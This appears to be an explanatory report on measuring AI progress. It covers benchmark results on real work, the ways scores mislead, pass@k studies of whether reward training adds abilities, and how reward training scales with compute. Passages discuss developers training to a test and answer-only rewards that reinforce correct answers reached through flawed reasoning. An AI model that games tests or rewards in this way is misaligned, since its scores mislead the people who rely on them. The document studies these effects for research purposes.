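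Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review their own work would not reliably catch these problems.

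Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, but in this test on Epoch's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points within weeks and OpenAI's gained nothing, although both moved up the index. With so few tasks, one or two unusual results could account for much of this. Even so, the index was a poor guide to which model would do better in this test.

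Epoch's pass mark makes progress harder to see. A model that improves from 65% to 82% still fails, so its count of passed tasks stays at zero. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. Epoch now automates part of that work. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, models will keep failing all the tasks that remain.

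Two other tests cover a wider range of paid work. OpenAI's GDPval takes tasks from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first results, from September 2025, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of cases. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 complete freelance projects. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

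These results are over a year old and predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable, so they don't show what current models can do. The difference between the results is still informative because they came out within weeks of each other. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas a freelance project can involve many files, unusual software and days of work. A model could do well on GDPval and still complete very few freelance projects.

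The choice of occupations also matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, since AI's effects are so uneven. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it despite poor results in software engineering. Two tests of valuable work therefore rank Astra and Fable 5.2 in opposite orders.

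### Why scores can mislead

Benchmarks vary in quality even before developers try to do well on them. When Epoch reviewed eight in October 2026, it verified one, judged three to be flawed and found too little information to assess the other four. Apart from outright errors, a score can give the wrong impression of progress in four main ways.

If a test's questions and answers appear in pre-training data, a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. A model with web access might also find the answer online, unless the tester blocks the relevant pages. Testing on private material avoids most of this problem. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on software that it licensed from companies and that is not on the public internet. The best model, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of attempts. This result doesn't show that leaked answers inflated other coding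 scores, because the private tasks may be harder, and there are only ten of them.

Epoch tested this more directly with a video game. Slay the Spire came out nearly a decade ago, so models have trained on a lot of writing about it. Its sequel came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but a model that relied mostly on memorized advice should still have done badly there. Top human players win an estimated 85% and 95% of runs, respectively, so a large gap remains even on a task with a clear score.

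Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions. A public benchmark with an automatic scorer is close to a training environment already, and a company can build thousands of similar tasks. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a student to the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The model does get better at that type of task, unlike a model that has memorized the answers. Its score is misleading only if people take it as a measure of broader ability, and how misleading depends on carry-over, the improvement on tasks the model wasn't trained on.

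Test makers prefer tasks with answer keys because grading by hand is slow and expensive. Naam argues that this favours clear-cut tasks over messy real work. The problem is worse than ordinary sampling bias for reward training, because answer keys also make tasks easy to train on. Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-3 and most of METR's tasks have answer keys, so both camps would expect their scores to rise whether or not the skills extend to work without them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has begun adding tasks that need judgement, and that its staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

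Saturation has the opposite effect and hides progress. GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The AI newsletter Latent Space describes the benchmark as completely saturated. Later models can score at most about two points higher, so a chart of these scores will level off even if mathematical ability keeps rising.

Time horizons have the same problem once models can do most of the long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from harder tasks, so its closeness to the January guess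 doesn't show that progress slowed after March.

### A lag or a ceiling

Optimists can accept nearly all of this evidence, because a model that is worse at open-ended work than at mathematics may still be improving at both. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, and Hong and colleagues expect more of Epoch's work to meet the staff standard as AI improves. On this view, progress on everyday work is following the same course as progress on mathematics but is at an earlier stage.

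The size of the gap can't settle the question, because the same gap can be a short delay or a lasting one. Suppose the 50% horizon is three hours for everyday work, as measured by OpenAI's delegated tasks, and 27 hours on the benchmark, a ninefold difference. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, everyday work is about 11 months behind. If the everyday horizon doubles only once a year while the benchmark horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, in a year they will be 6 hours and about 270 hours, a 45-fold difference. Everyday work would still be improving, but it would fall further behind each year.

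Naam's data support the second picture. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark projections implied. Four months is short, though, and staff may give agents harder or vaguer work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Results from a fixed set of real tasks, given to each new model under the same conditions, would be much better evidence.

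Sceptics also answer that improvement on open-ended work may come from the parts that are easy to check. A research task includes writing code and making tables as well as deciding what the results mean. A model could steadily get better at the first two without ever improving at the third, like the chess engine that levels off on a test with trivia questions. The average score on Epoch's rubric would then rise more slowly well before it reached 100%. Readers could tell whether this was happening only if Epoch published which requirements each new model meets.

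| What to observe | Result that favours a lag | Result that favours a ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed set of real tasks from inside companies | The horizon doubles about as fast as on benchmarks | The horizon grows much more slowly, or stops growing |
| Requirements missed in hand-graded work | New models meet requirements of judgement that earlier ones missed | New models keep missing the same ones while the average rises |
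| Tests on private material that developers have not trained for | Scores rise along with public benchmarks | Scores rise only after developers build similar environments |
| Horizons at 80% and 90% success | They grow as fast as the 50% horizon | They stay short while the 50% horizon grows |

None of these results would settle the question after one generation of models. Another near-perfect score on a public test with an answer key would add very little evidence, because sceptics and optimists both expect more such scores.

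## Whether reward training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Reward training makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt. The model may have learned to do something new, or it may just be more reliable at finding solutions that the base model already found occasionally. If the second explanation accounts for all the gains, reward training can't take a model beyond what its base model can already do. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving base models hundreds of attempts at each problem.

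### One attempt or many

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, researchers have the model attempt the problem n times, count the correct attempts, and calculate the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one correct one. For example, one correct attempt out of 256 gives a pass@8 of 8/256, or about 3%. The model's score on a benchmark is the average pass@k over its problems.

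A model that solves far more problems than another when each gets one attempt can solve fewer when each gets many. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a test each time it tries. After reward training, it always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 70% |
| 16 | 15% | 70% |
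| 64 | 47% | 70% |
| 120 | 70% | 70% |
| 256 | 92% | 70% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who wants a single answer. The base model's extra solutions help only someone who can pick them out, such as a programmer with good tests.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in real models. They compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and mathematical questions about images. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and came mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with one of Meta's Llama models. Reward training started from a base model for mathematics and from a model with some further training for programming and images. Each model got up to 128 attempts per problem on most of the mathematics tests and up to 1,024 on small,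 hard ones such as AIME.

The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models they were trained from caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

Longer training widened the gap in one experiment. Yue and colleagues used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

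| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the new ones. Late in the run, the model mostly improved on problems it had already practised, and it could no longer solve some others even occasionally.

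Not every training algorithm reduced the number of these problems the model could solve. After training with one called Reinforce++, the model solved 69.7% within 256 attempts, slightly more than the base model, but the difference is about five problems out of 821. None of the six algorithms clearly increased the number solved within that many attempts.

Results on individual problems are similar. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model had solved 19 of those.

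Yue and colleagues also checked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. The base model predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as it predicted the more typical of its own. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two AIME problems, and because an average over hundreds of tokens can hide a single unlikely step on which the whole solution depends.

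Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. The researchers concluded that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while reward training as developers then practised it stayed within the base model's limits.

### Why training can lose solutions

The proposed cause is that training can reinforce only solutions the model already finds, since a problem it never solves gives no signal. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero face the same restriction, yet they started from random play and discovered strategies no person had taught them. Yue and colleagues point out that Go offers far fewer choices than language. A program that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so reward training has to start from a model that already writes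 sensible text. Starting there makes the first successes possible but also keeps most attempts close to what the base model would have written.

This explains why a model might fail to gain new solutions, but not why it would lose old ones. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes the loss to training on easier problems at the same time. When a model rarely solves a problem, most groups of attempts contain no success. These groups do not reward the wrong answers, but training on the easier problems changes the same parameters and makes the model's output less varied. The rare solution can become much rarer before it ever appears in a group, and nothing then makes it more common again.

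On this account, the losses should be concentrated among problems that the base model solves between roughly 0.2% and 10% of the time. The model solves easier problems often enough during training to preserve its ability on them, and it has little ability to lose on harder ones. Zhou suggests keeping the model close to the base model on these rarely solved problems and applying the usual reward training to the rest. The argument is more useful than the paper's measurements, which are inconsistent because they include 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 overall.

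Lower variety only partly explains why the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model choose its tokens more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's, it solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the base model. Random variation in wording does not restore a solution method that the model has almost stopped using.

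### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes, and luck matters more as k grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model ByteDance trained from it using the *DAPO* recipe. A smaller reasoning model graded each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of the grades by hand.

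The base model caught up as usual on the ordinary measure, but on the stricter one the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier tests because the base model could already solve most problems within a few attempts. Reward training brought no improvement on Minerva.

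Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve a model's reasoning. Suppose 20% of the model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that sound attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation about 0.44. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a sound attempt scores +1.46 on average and an unsound one −0.36. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common.

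The effect holds only on average, because lucky guesses still get a positive score. When Wen and colleagues repeated the ByteDance training, the model soon got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

Guessing probably doesn't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They read their smaller base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and judged that five out of six problems had at least one attempt with valid reasoning. They also found that base models caught up with trained models in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck. But Wen and colleagues cite a reward-trained model from Nvidia that kept its lead on a recent set of programming problems. The stricter count shows that ordinary pass@k exaggerates what a base model can do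 on tests with short answers, but the base model may still be capable of the trained model's reasoning, because a gap at 1,024 attempts might close at 100,000.

### Longer training and more attempts

Another reply is that the academic experiments stopped too soon. Nvidia used its ProRL recipe to train a small model for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions exactly. The recipe's developers suspected that earlier studies had used too narrow a set of tasks and ended before the model had explored much. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, the ProRL team saw new patterns of reasoning emerge but acknowledged some loss on pass@k.

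Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model stopped improving in mathematics after about 3,000 steps and got slightly worse with more training. When they restarted from that point and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512, the model began to improve again.

Their explanation is that a training step can make a correct output less likely if the group of attempts happens to miss it, because raising the probability of some outputs lowers that of others. This can happen even if the step improves the model overall. An output with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, 10,000 of them correct, small groups made some correct tokens less likely. With very large groups, every correct token gained probability.

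The simulation is much simpler than real training because each attempt is a single token instead of a long solution. Larger groups also need more compute per problem, though the *BroRL* team partly offset this by using their hardware more efficiently. A higher average score in mathematics is not direct evidence that the model solves problems its base model could not. The experiment does establish that a training setting can cause a flat curve. Yue and colleagues had tried a smaller change, from 8 attempts to 32, which helped a little at large k but did not make the trained model outperform the base model.

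### From single steps to long solutions

Many hard problems take a long series of steps, each of which a model may be able to do some of the time. Suppose a model must get twenty steps right to solve a problem and has the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 50%, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts, but raising the chance to 99% lets it succeed 82% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | Whole solution in one attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts |
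| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 18% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 90% | 12% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 82% | nearly 100% |

A base model that gets each step right 50% of the time would look incapable of solving a long problem in any practical test. Reward training on short problems, where successes are common, could make each step reliable enough for the model to solve the long problem. The model could then do something the base model practically never did, even though training had added no new kind of step.

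In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with four invented systems of algebra, including one modelled on a Rubik's Cube. Because the rules were invented, similar problems were unlikely to have appeared in the models' earlier training. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 tasks that each needed a single operation, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five operations in a row.

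The base models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training on single operations alone, the models solved 22.6% of them at least one time in eight, averaging 60% success on those. The product of a model's success rates on the separate operations also predicted its success on the whole problem fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

A base model can fail a problem 128 times in a row and still be able to solve it. If it gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, and all 128 attempts would fail in 73% of tests. Yue and colleagues might say that the base model already had the ability and needed more attempts to show it. Wang and colleagues count an ability as new if the model goes from no successes in a large sample to regular success.

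For short problems, whether reward training adds abilities or brings out existing ones is largely a disagreement about the word "ability". For long problems, the distinction matters in practice, because the number of attempts a base model needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the model gets each step right 50% of the time, a 100-step solution would take about 10³⁰ attempts, far more than any developer could run.

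The calculation leaves out models' ability to notice and repair mistakes, which makes long solutions easier than the formula implies. It also leaves out the need to work out which steps to take, as real problems require, because Wang and colleagues' test problems specified the series of operations. More than three-quarters of the previously unsolved problems did not reach the threshold of one success in eight. The Llama and Gemma models also became worse at some single operations they had done well before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training on the average reward, which can rise even while one skill declines.

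### Help with the first success

If practice on easier problems is not enough, a developer can give the model a few examples of how to solve the harder ones. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a training method this way in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones it solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 of these, and the model learned to imitate them. They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO on problems that matched its current level. They repeated the cycle three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

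The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately. After the three cycles, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the gain is not evidence for reward training alone. The baselines also look too low. One of the five models, which Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical reasoning, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt here. If something in the test held the base models back, part of the improvement may come from recovering skills they already had. With those reservations, the experiment supports the limited claim that a few dozen worked examples may be enough to turn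 some problems without a reward signal into problems a model can practise on. For a frontier model, the difficulty would be finding a teacher that can solve problems the model cannot.

### How far away is the ceiling?

A sceptic can accept these replies and still expect a ceiling. If reward training works by making existing steps more reliable, it can reach solutions that combine those steps, but not solutions that need a step the model never takes. This ceiling would be well above the base model's ordinary performance.

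The ceiling on what reward training can reach by bringing out existing abilities depends on how rare a step has to be before it counts as missing from the base model. Language models give almost any text some tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. A claim about what the base model can do therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. In their competition experiment, the base model solved 69% of the test problems within 256 attempts, while the longest-trained version solved 28% in one attempt. Reward training that only brought out existing solutions could therefore more than double the one-attempt score before reaching the ceiling. Allowing more attempts would raise the ceiling further.

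Whether such a ceiling falls short of AGI depends on what AGI has to do. Much ordinary professional work may consist of steps that a base model already takes some of the time, but in sequences too long for it to complete. If so, reliable execution could be enough for Legg's minimal AGI. Hassabis's test of deriving general relativity from the physics of 1911 would probably require at least one idea that a base model would almost never produce. No one has measured how much valuable work is of each kind, so the argument for a distant ceiling does not show that the ceiling is below AGI.

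### A base model that keeps changing

The experiments compare a trained model with the base model it came from, but laboratories replace their base models over time. They also add a stage, which many researchers call mid-training, between text prediction and reward training. In this stage the model still learns by prediction, but on material that resembles the tasks ahead. Examples include Xiaomi's records of software agents at work and synthetic reasoning, meaning worked solutions written by a model. A developer can discard the solutions that reach a wrong answer.

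Such training makes early successes in the reward stage more common. If it raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0.1% to 5%, the share of 16-attempt groups with no success falls from 98% to 44%, so the problem begins to provide a useful signal. It can also introduce steps that the base model hardly ever took, as distillation from DeepSeek-R1 did for the smaller Qwen model.

Wen and colleagues use the first effect to explain why DeepSeek got poor results from reward training alone on a 32-billion-parameter base model, but good results from distillation. They argue that too few of that model's attempts used sound reasoning, and too many reached the right answer without it. They conclude that developers often need to teach a model to reason properly before reward training starts. Yue and colleagues likewise suggest that a distilled model may be a better starting point.

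The distillation result also complicates their own conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 gained much of its reasoning ability from reward training, and training on its solutions then raised the limit of another model. R1 was also far larger than its student and knew more, so reward training does not account for all of the improvement. But a laboratory can do something similar with its own models by using reward training to find solutions that a base model reaches once in a thousand attempts, then adding them to the training data of the next base model. The new model might solve those problems often and get its first occasional successes on harder ones.

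Each round of this process could match what Yue and colleagues found, with the trained model producing only solutions that its immediate base model sometimes produced. After several rounds, the newest model could still solve problems far beyond the first base model's abilities. A comparison with a fixed base model measures what one run of reward training adds, but it can't show whether the whole process, which the laboratories are relying on, levels off.

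The process could still run out of new material. If reward training makes solutions less varied, the next base model will learn from a narrower set, unless the developer keeps rare methods or adds work by people and other models. A laboratory at the frontier also has no stronger model to imitate, so its new solutions have to come from its own models' lucky successes, combinations of known steps, or experts.

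### From small models to frontier systems

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Most of the runs were also short. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps and Yue and colleagues for up to 450 on competition problems, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. The point where a small base model catches up with its trained version is therefore a poor guide to whether a frontier model's curves would cross, or where.

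Whatever the model's size, rare solutions are easy to miss in small groups of attempts, and small gains in reliability add up over long tasks. A larger base model would probably solve more problems occasionally, so reward training could bring out more of these solutions but could also lose more of them.

Frontier training also uses different tasks. In most of the small experiments, a model wrote one solution and received one score. An agent working on a software project can run its code, read the error message and try again, so each attempt can use information that was not in the model. Yue and colleagues suggest this kind of interaction as one possible way to exceed the base model's limits, but they did not test it. Language models have since solved open mathematical problems, though it is not possible to tell from a finished proof which phase of training made it possible.

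A laboratory could provide better evidence by publishing pass@k scores for several generations of base models and their trained versions, using new problems and checking the reasoning. If reward training keeps bringing out only what each base model could already do, the trained model's lead should disappear at large k in every generation. If the wider process is also running out of new solutions, the base models' scores at large k should stop rising from one generation to the next.

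## How much improvement more reward training buys

Reward training could stop being worth the money while still far from any ceiling. In OpenAI's published charts, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points, so each gain costs ten times as much as the one before. How soon this becomes unaffordable depends on the size of the gains and how quickly developers' computing power grows.

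### Ord's estimate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord estimated how much accuracy improves with compute, using OpenAI's two o1 charts, which plot AIME accuracy against reward-training compute and against inference compute. A roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reward-training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

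Reward training therefore gained roughly half as many points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases (10,000 times the compute) instead of two (100 times). In a chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, accuracy rose at a similar rate, from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reward training that covered first o1 and then o3.

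The figure of 10,000 is rounded up. A gain of 60 points would take about 4,300 times more compute at 33 points per hundredfold increase, and about 7,400 times more at the rate on the o3 chart.

Ord also compared the models' token use. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reward training as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. The extra training therefore had about the same effect as tripling inference compute, which fits the same ratio. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on a software test and a science test. That would also fit the ratio if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reward training, but Ord inferred this figure and OpenAI had not disclosed it.

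Developers could ignore the poor rate at first because they used so little compute for reward training. The table shows how a tenfold increase in reward training changes total compute, with pre-training set to one unit.

| Reward training before the increase | Total compute before | Total compute after | Increase in the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
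| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

In November 2025, Ord thought the leading laboratories were close to the third row. By then, reward training had grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Ord expected a further 10-fold or 100-fold increase to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which the cheap gains would be over. Further progress would have to come mainly from longer answers, which users pay for every time.

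### Weak points in the estimate

The straight lines on OpenAI's charts are probably the middle of an S-shaped curve, as Ord acknowledges, since no score can pass 100%. A test also covers only a limited range of difficulty. The training that takes a model from 20% to 80% on AIME might barely raise its score on a much harder test. The 10,000-fold figure is the increase in training needed to cross one such range, and nobody knows how many ranges lie between current models and AGI.

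The comparison between o1 and o3 is also uncertain, because o3 may have had a better base model, better training tasks or a better algorithm, and the chart would show the resulting gains as gains from compute. In that case, compute alone improves models even less than Ord estimated, but developers have other ways to improve them.

The effects of reward training and inference compute are also hard to separate because each depends on the other. Ord compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude, one from before reasoning training and one probably derived from it. The newer version could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its improvement came from the extra length. Reward training made that length useful, so attributing the improvement to inference alone understates what the training achieved. On the other hand, if o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's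 did, some of the gain on the training chart came from extra tokens.

Ord's most striking estimate, that one GPT-sized step would take a million times more reward training, is also his least certain. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggested that matching a hundredfold increase in training takes about a thousandfold increase in inference. The o1 charts suggest that reward training needs about twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, which turns the thousandfold increase into a million-fold one. For Grok 4, xAI's model of July 2025, this would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five new data centres of the same size. But an error in any of these steps carries through to the final estimate. Using the unrounded slopes from the o1 charts reduces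 the million to about 280,000, and a more favourable rate between training and inference would reduce it much further.

### One bit per attempt

Ord also suggests that the rate is poor because reward training provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as text prediction does.

A pass-or-fail result has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It carries less when the outcome is predictable. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is:

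bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Information in one result |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |

A model that writes a million tokens before it gets a pass-or-fail reward receives at most one bit of information from that reward. In pre-training, the model predicts every token and is corrected on each one. If each token carried two bits that the model had failed to predict (an illustrative figure), a million tokens would supply two million bits. The gap grows with the length of the task, since a 10,000-token solution gives up to a hundred times as much information per token as a million-token one. This is a problem for laboratories that want to train models on projects lasting days.

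The reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from predicting a token concerns that particular text, such as whether the writer chose "big" or "large". A test result shows whether the model's approach worked, which is what the developer wants to improve. A model that already has many approaches needs little information to choose between them. Twenty yes-or-no results are enough to pick one approach out of a million if each result rules out half of those remaining, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

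*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes reward training in much this way. In its mathematical model, a language model first selects a strategy and then carries it out, and reward training changes how often it selects each strategy. The paper also compares a Qwen model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training in mathematics. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question, though a larger sample might have included it.

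Reward training may also do less damage than imitation to a model's other abilities. In the mathematical model, reward training makes every strategy that works on the training tasks more likely and keeps the base model's preferences among them, whereas imitation makes only the strategies in the examples more likely. Google's Gemma got worse in every other area tested after imitating 40,000 worked solutions in mathematics. A Qwen model produced those solutions, so a mismatch between the two models may explain part of the damage. Reward training also caused losses, and it often had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma.

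This reply is strong when the model already has a suitable strategy and needs to use it more often, but much weaker when the model lacks knowledge, because a pass-or-fail result cannot supply the missing fact or technique. Developers can get more information from each attempt by scoring parts of the work separately, but then they need a reliable scorer for every part.

### A curve with a ceiling

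Ord had to read values off a company's charts. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran their own experiments, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers set aside 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve to the results:

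R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of correct attempts after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A change to the training method can raise A, which improves the final result, or change C_mid and B, which only makes the model reach the same result sooner.

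The team's standard recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 61%, a C_mid of 2,542 GPU-hours and a B of 1.92. With these values, the model makes half of its gain in the first 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% with twice that compute and 99% with ten times as much. Another tenfold increase would add almost nothing. This is a much worse outlook than in OpenAI's charts, where the lines are straight and every tenfold increase adds the same amount.

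The ceiling, however, belongs to one model practising the same problems again and again. It rose when the researchers changed the conditions.

| Change | Fitted ceiling |
| --- | --- |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, in an early version of the recipe | 52% to 61% |
| 2,048 attempts per training step instead of 768 | 61% to 64.5% |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 61% to 64.5% |
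| A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout | 71%, against 61% to 64.5% for the small model |

The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reward-training compute. Rounding errors can also make a curve level off, regardless of what the model is able to learn. Laboratories usually generate attempts with one program and update the model with another, and rounding makes the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training formula depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors can spoil the updates.

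The formula that limits how far each token's probability can move also affected the ceiling in the early experiments. Replacing ByteDance's version with a newer one called CISPO raised the ceiling considerably. Other choices, such as how to normalize the scores, how to average over tokens and whether to penalize long answers, mostly changed the speed of improvement.

Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about two choices. In their abstract, they write that the order of training problems and the method of overlapping generation with updates mainly affect speed. Yet in one experiment, dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling, and an appendix describes the overlapping method as one of the few choices that shift it. When the researchers later reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, the ceilings differed by no more than the margin of error,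 about two percentage points. Even the arithmetic made little difference to the small model in that test, so the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the recipe.

### Two ceilings from the same early results

Khatri and colleagues want to predict the results of an expensive run from its early part. In their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. By their own formula, though, the model had already made about 93% of its gain by the halfway point, so the bend in the curve was already visible and there was little left to predict.

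Before the bend appears, very different ceilings can fit the same results. The two curves below both start at 20%. The first has a ceiling of 60%, a B of 1 and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 90%, a B of 0.88 and a C_mid of 26,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Score with a 60% ceiling | Score with a 90% ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2,000 | 26.7% | 26.6% |
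| 4,000 | 31.4% | 31.3% |
| 8,000 | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| 16,000 | 44.6% | 47.6% |
| 64,000 | 54.6% | 68.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 87.3% |

Over the first 8,000 GPU-hours, the curves stay within about half a percentage point of each other, a gap that noise could easily hide. A developer would have to use at least twice as much compute to see a clear difference, and eight times as much to see a large one.

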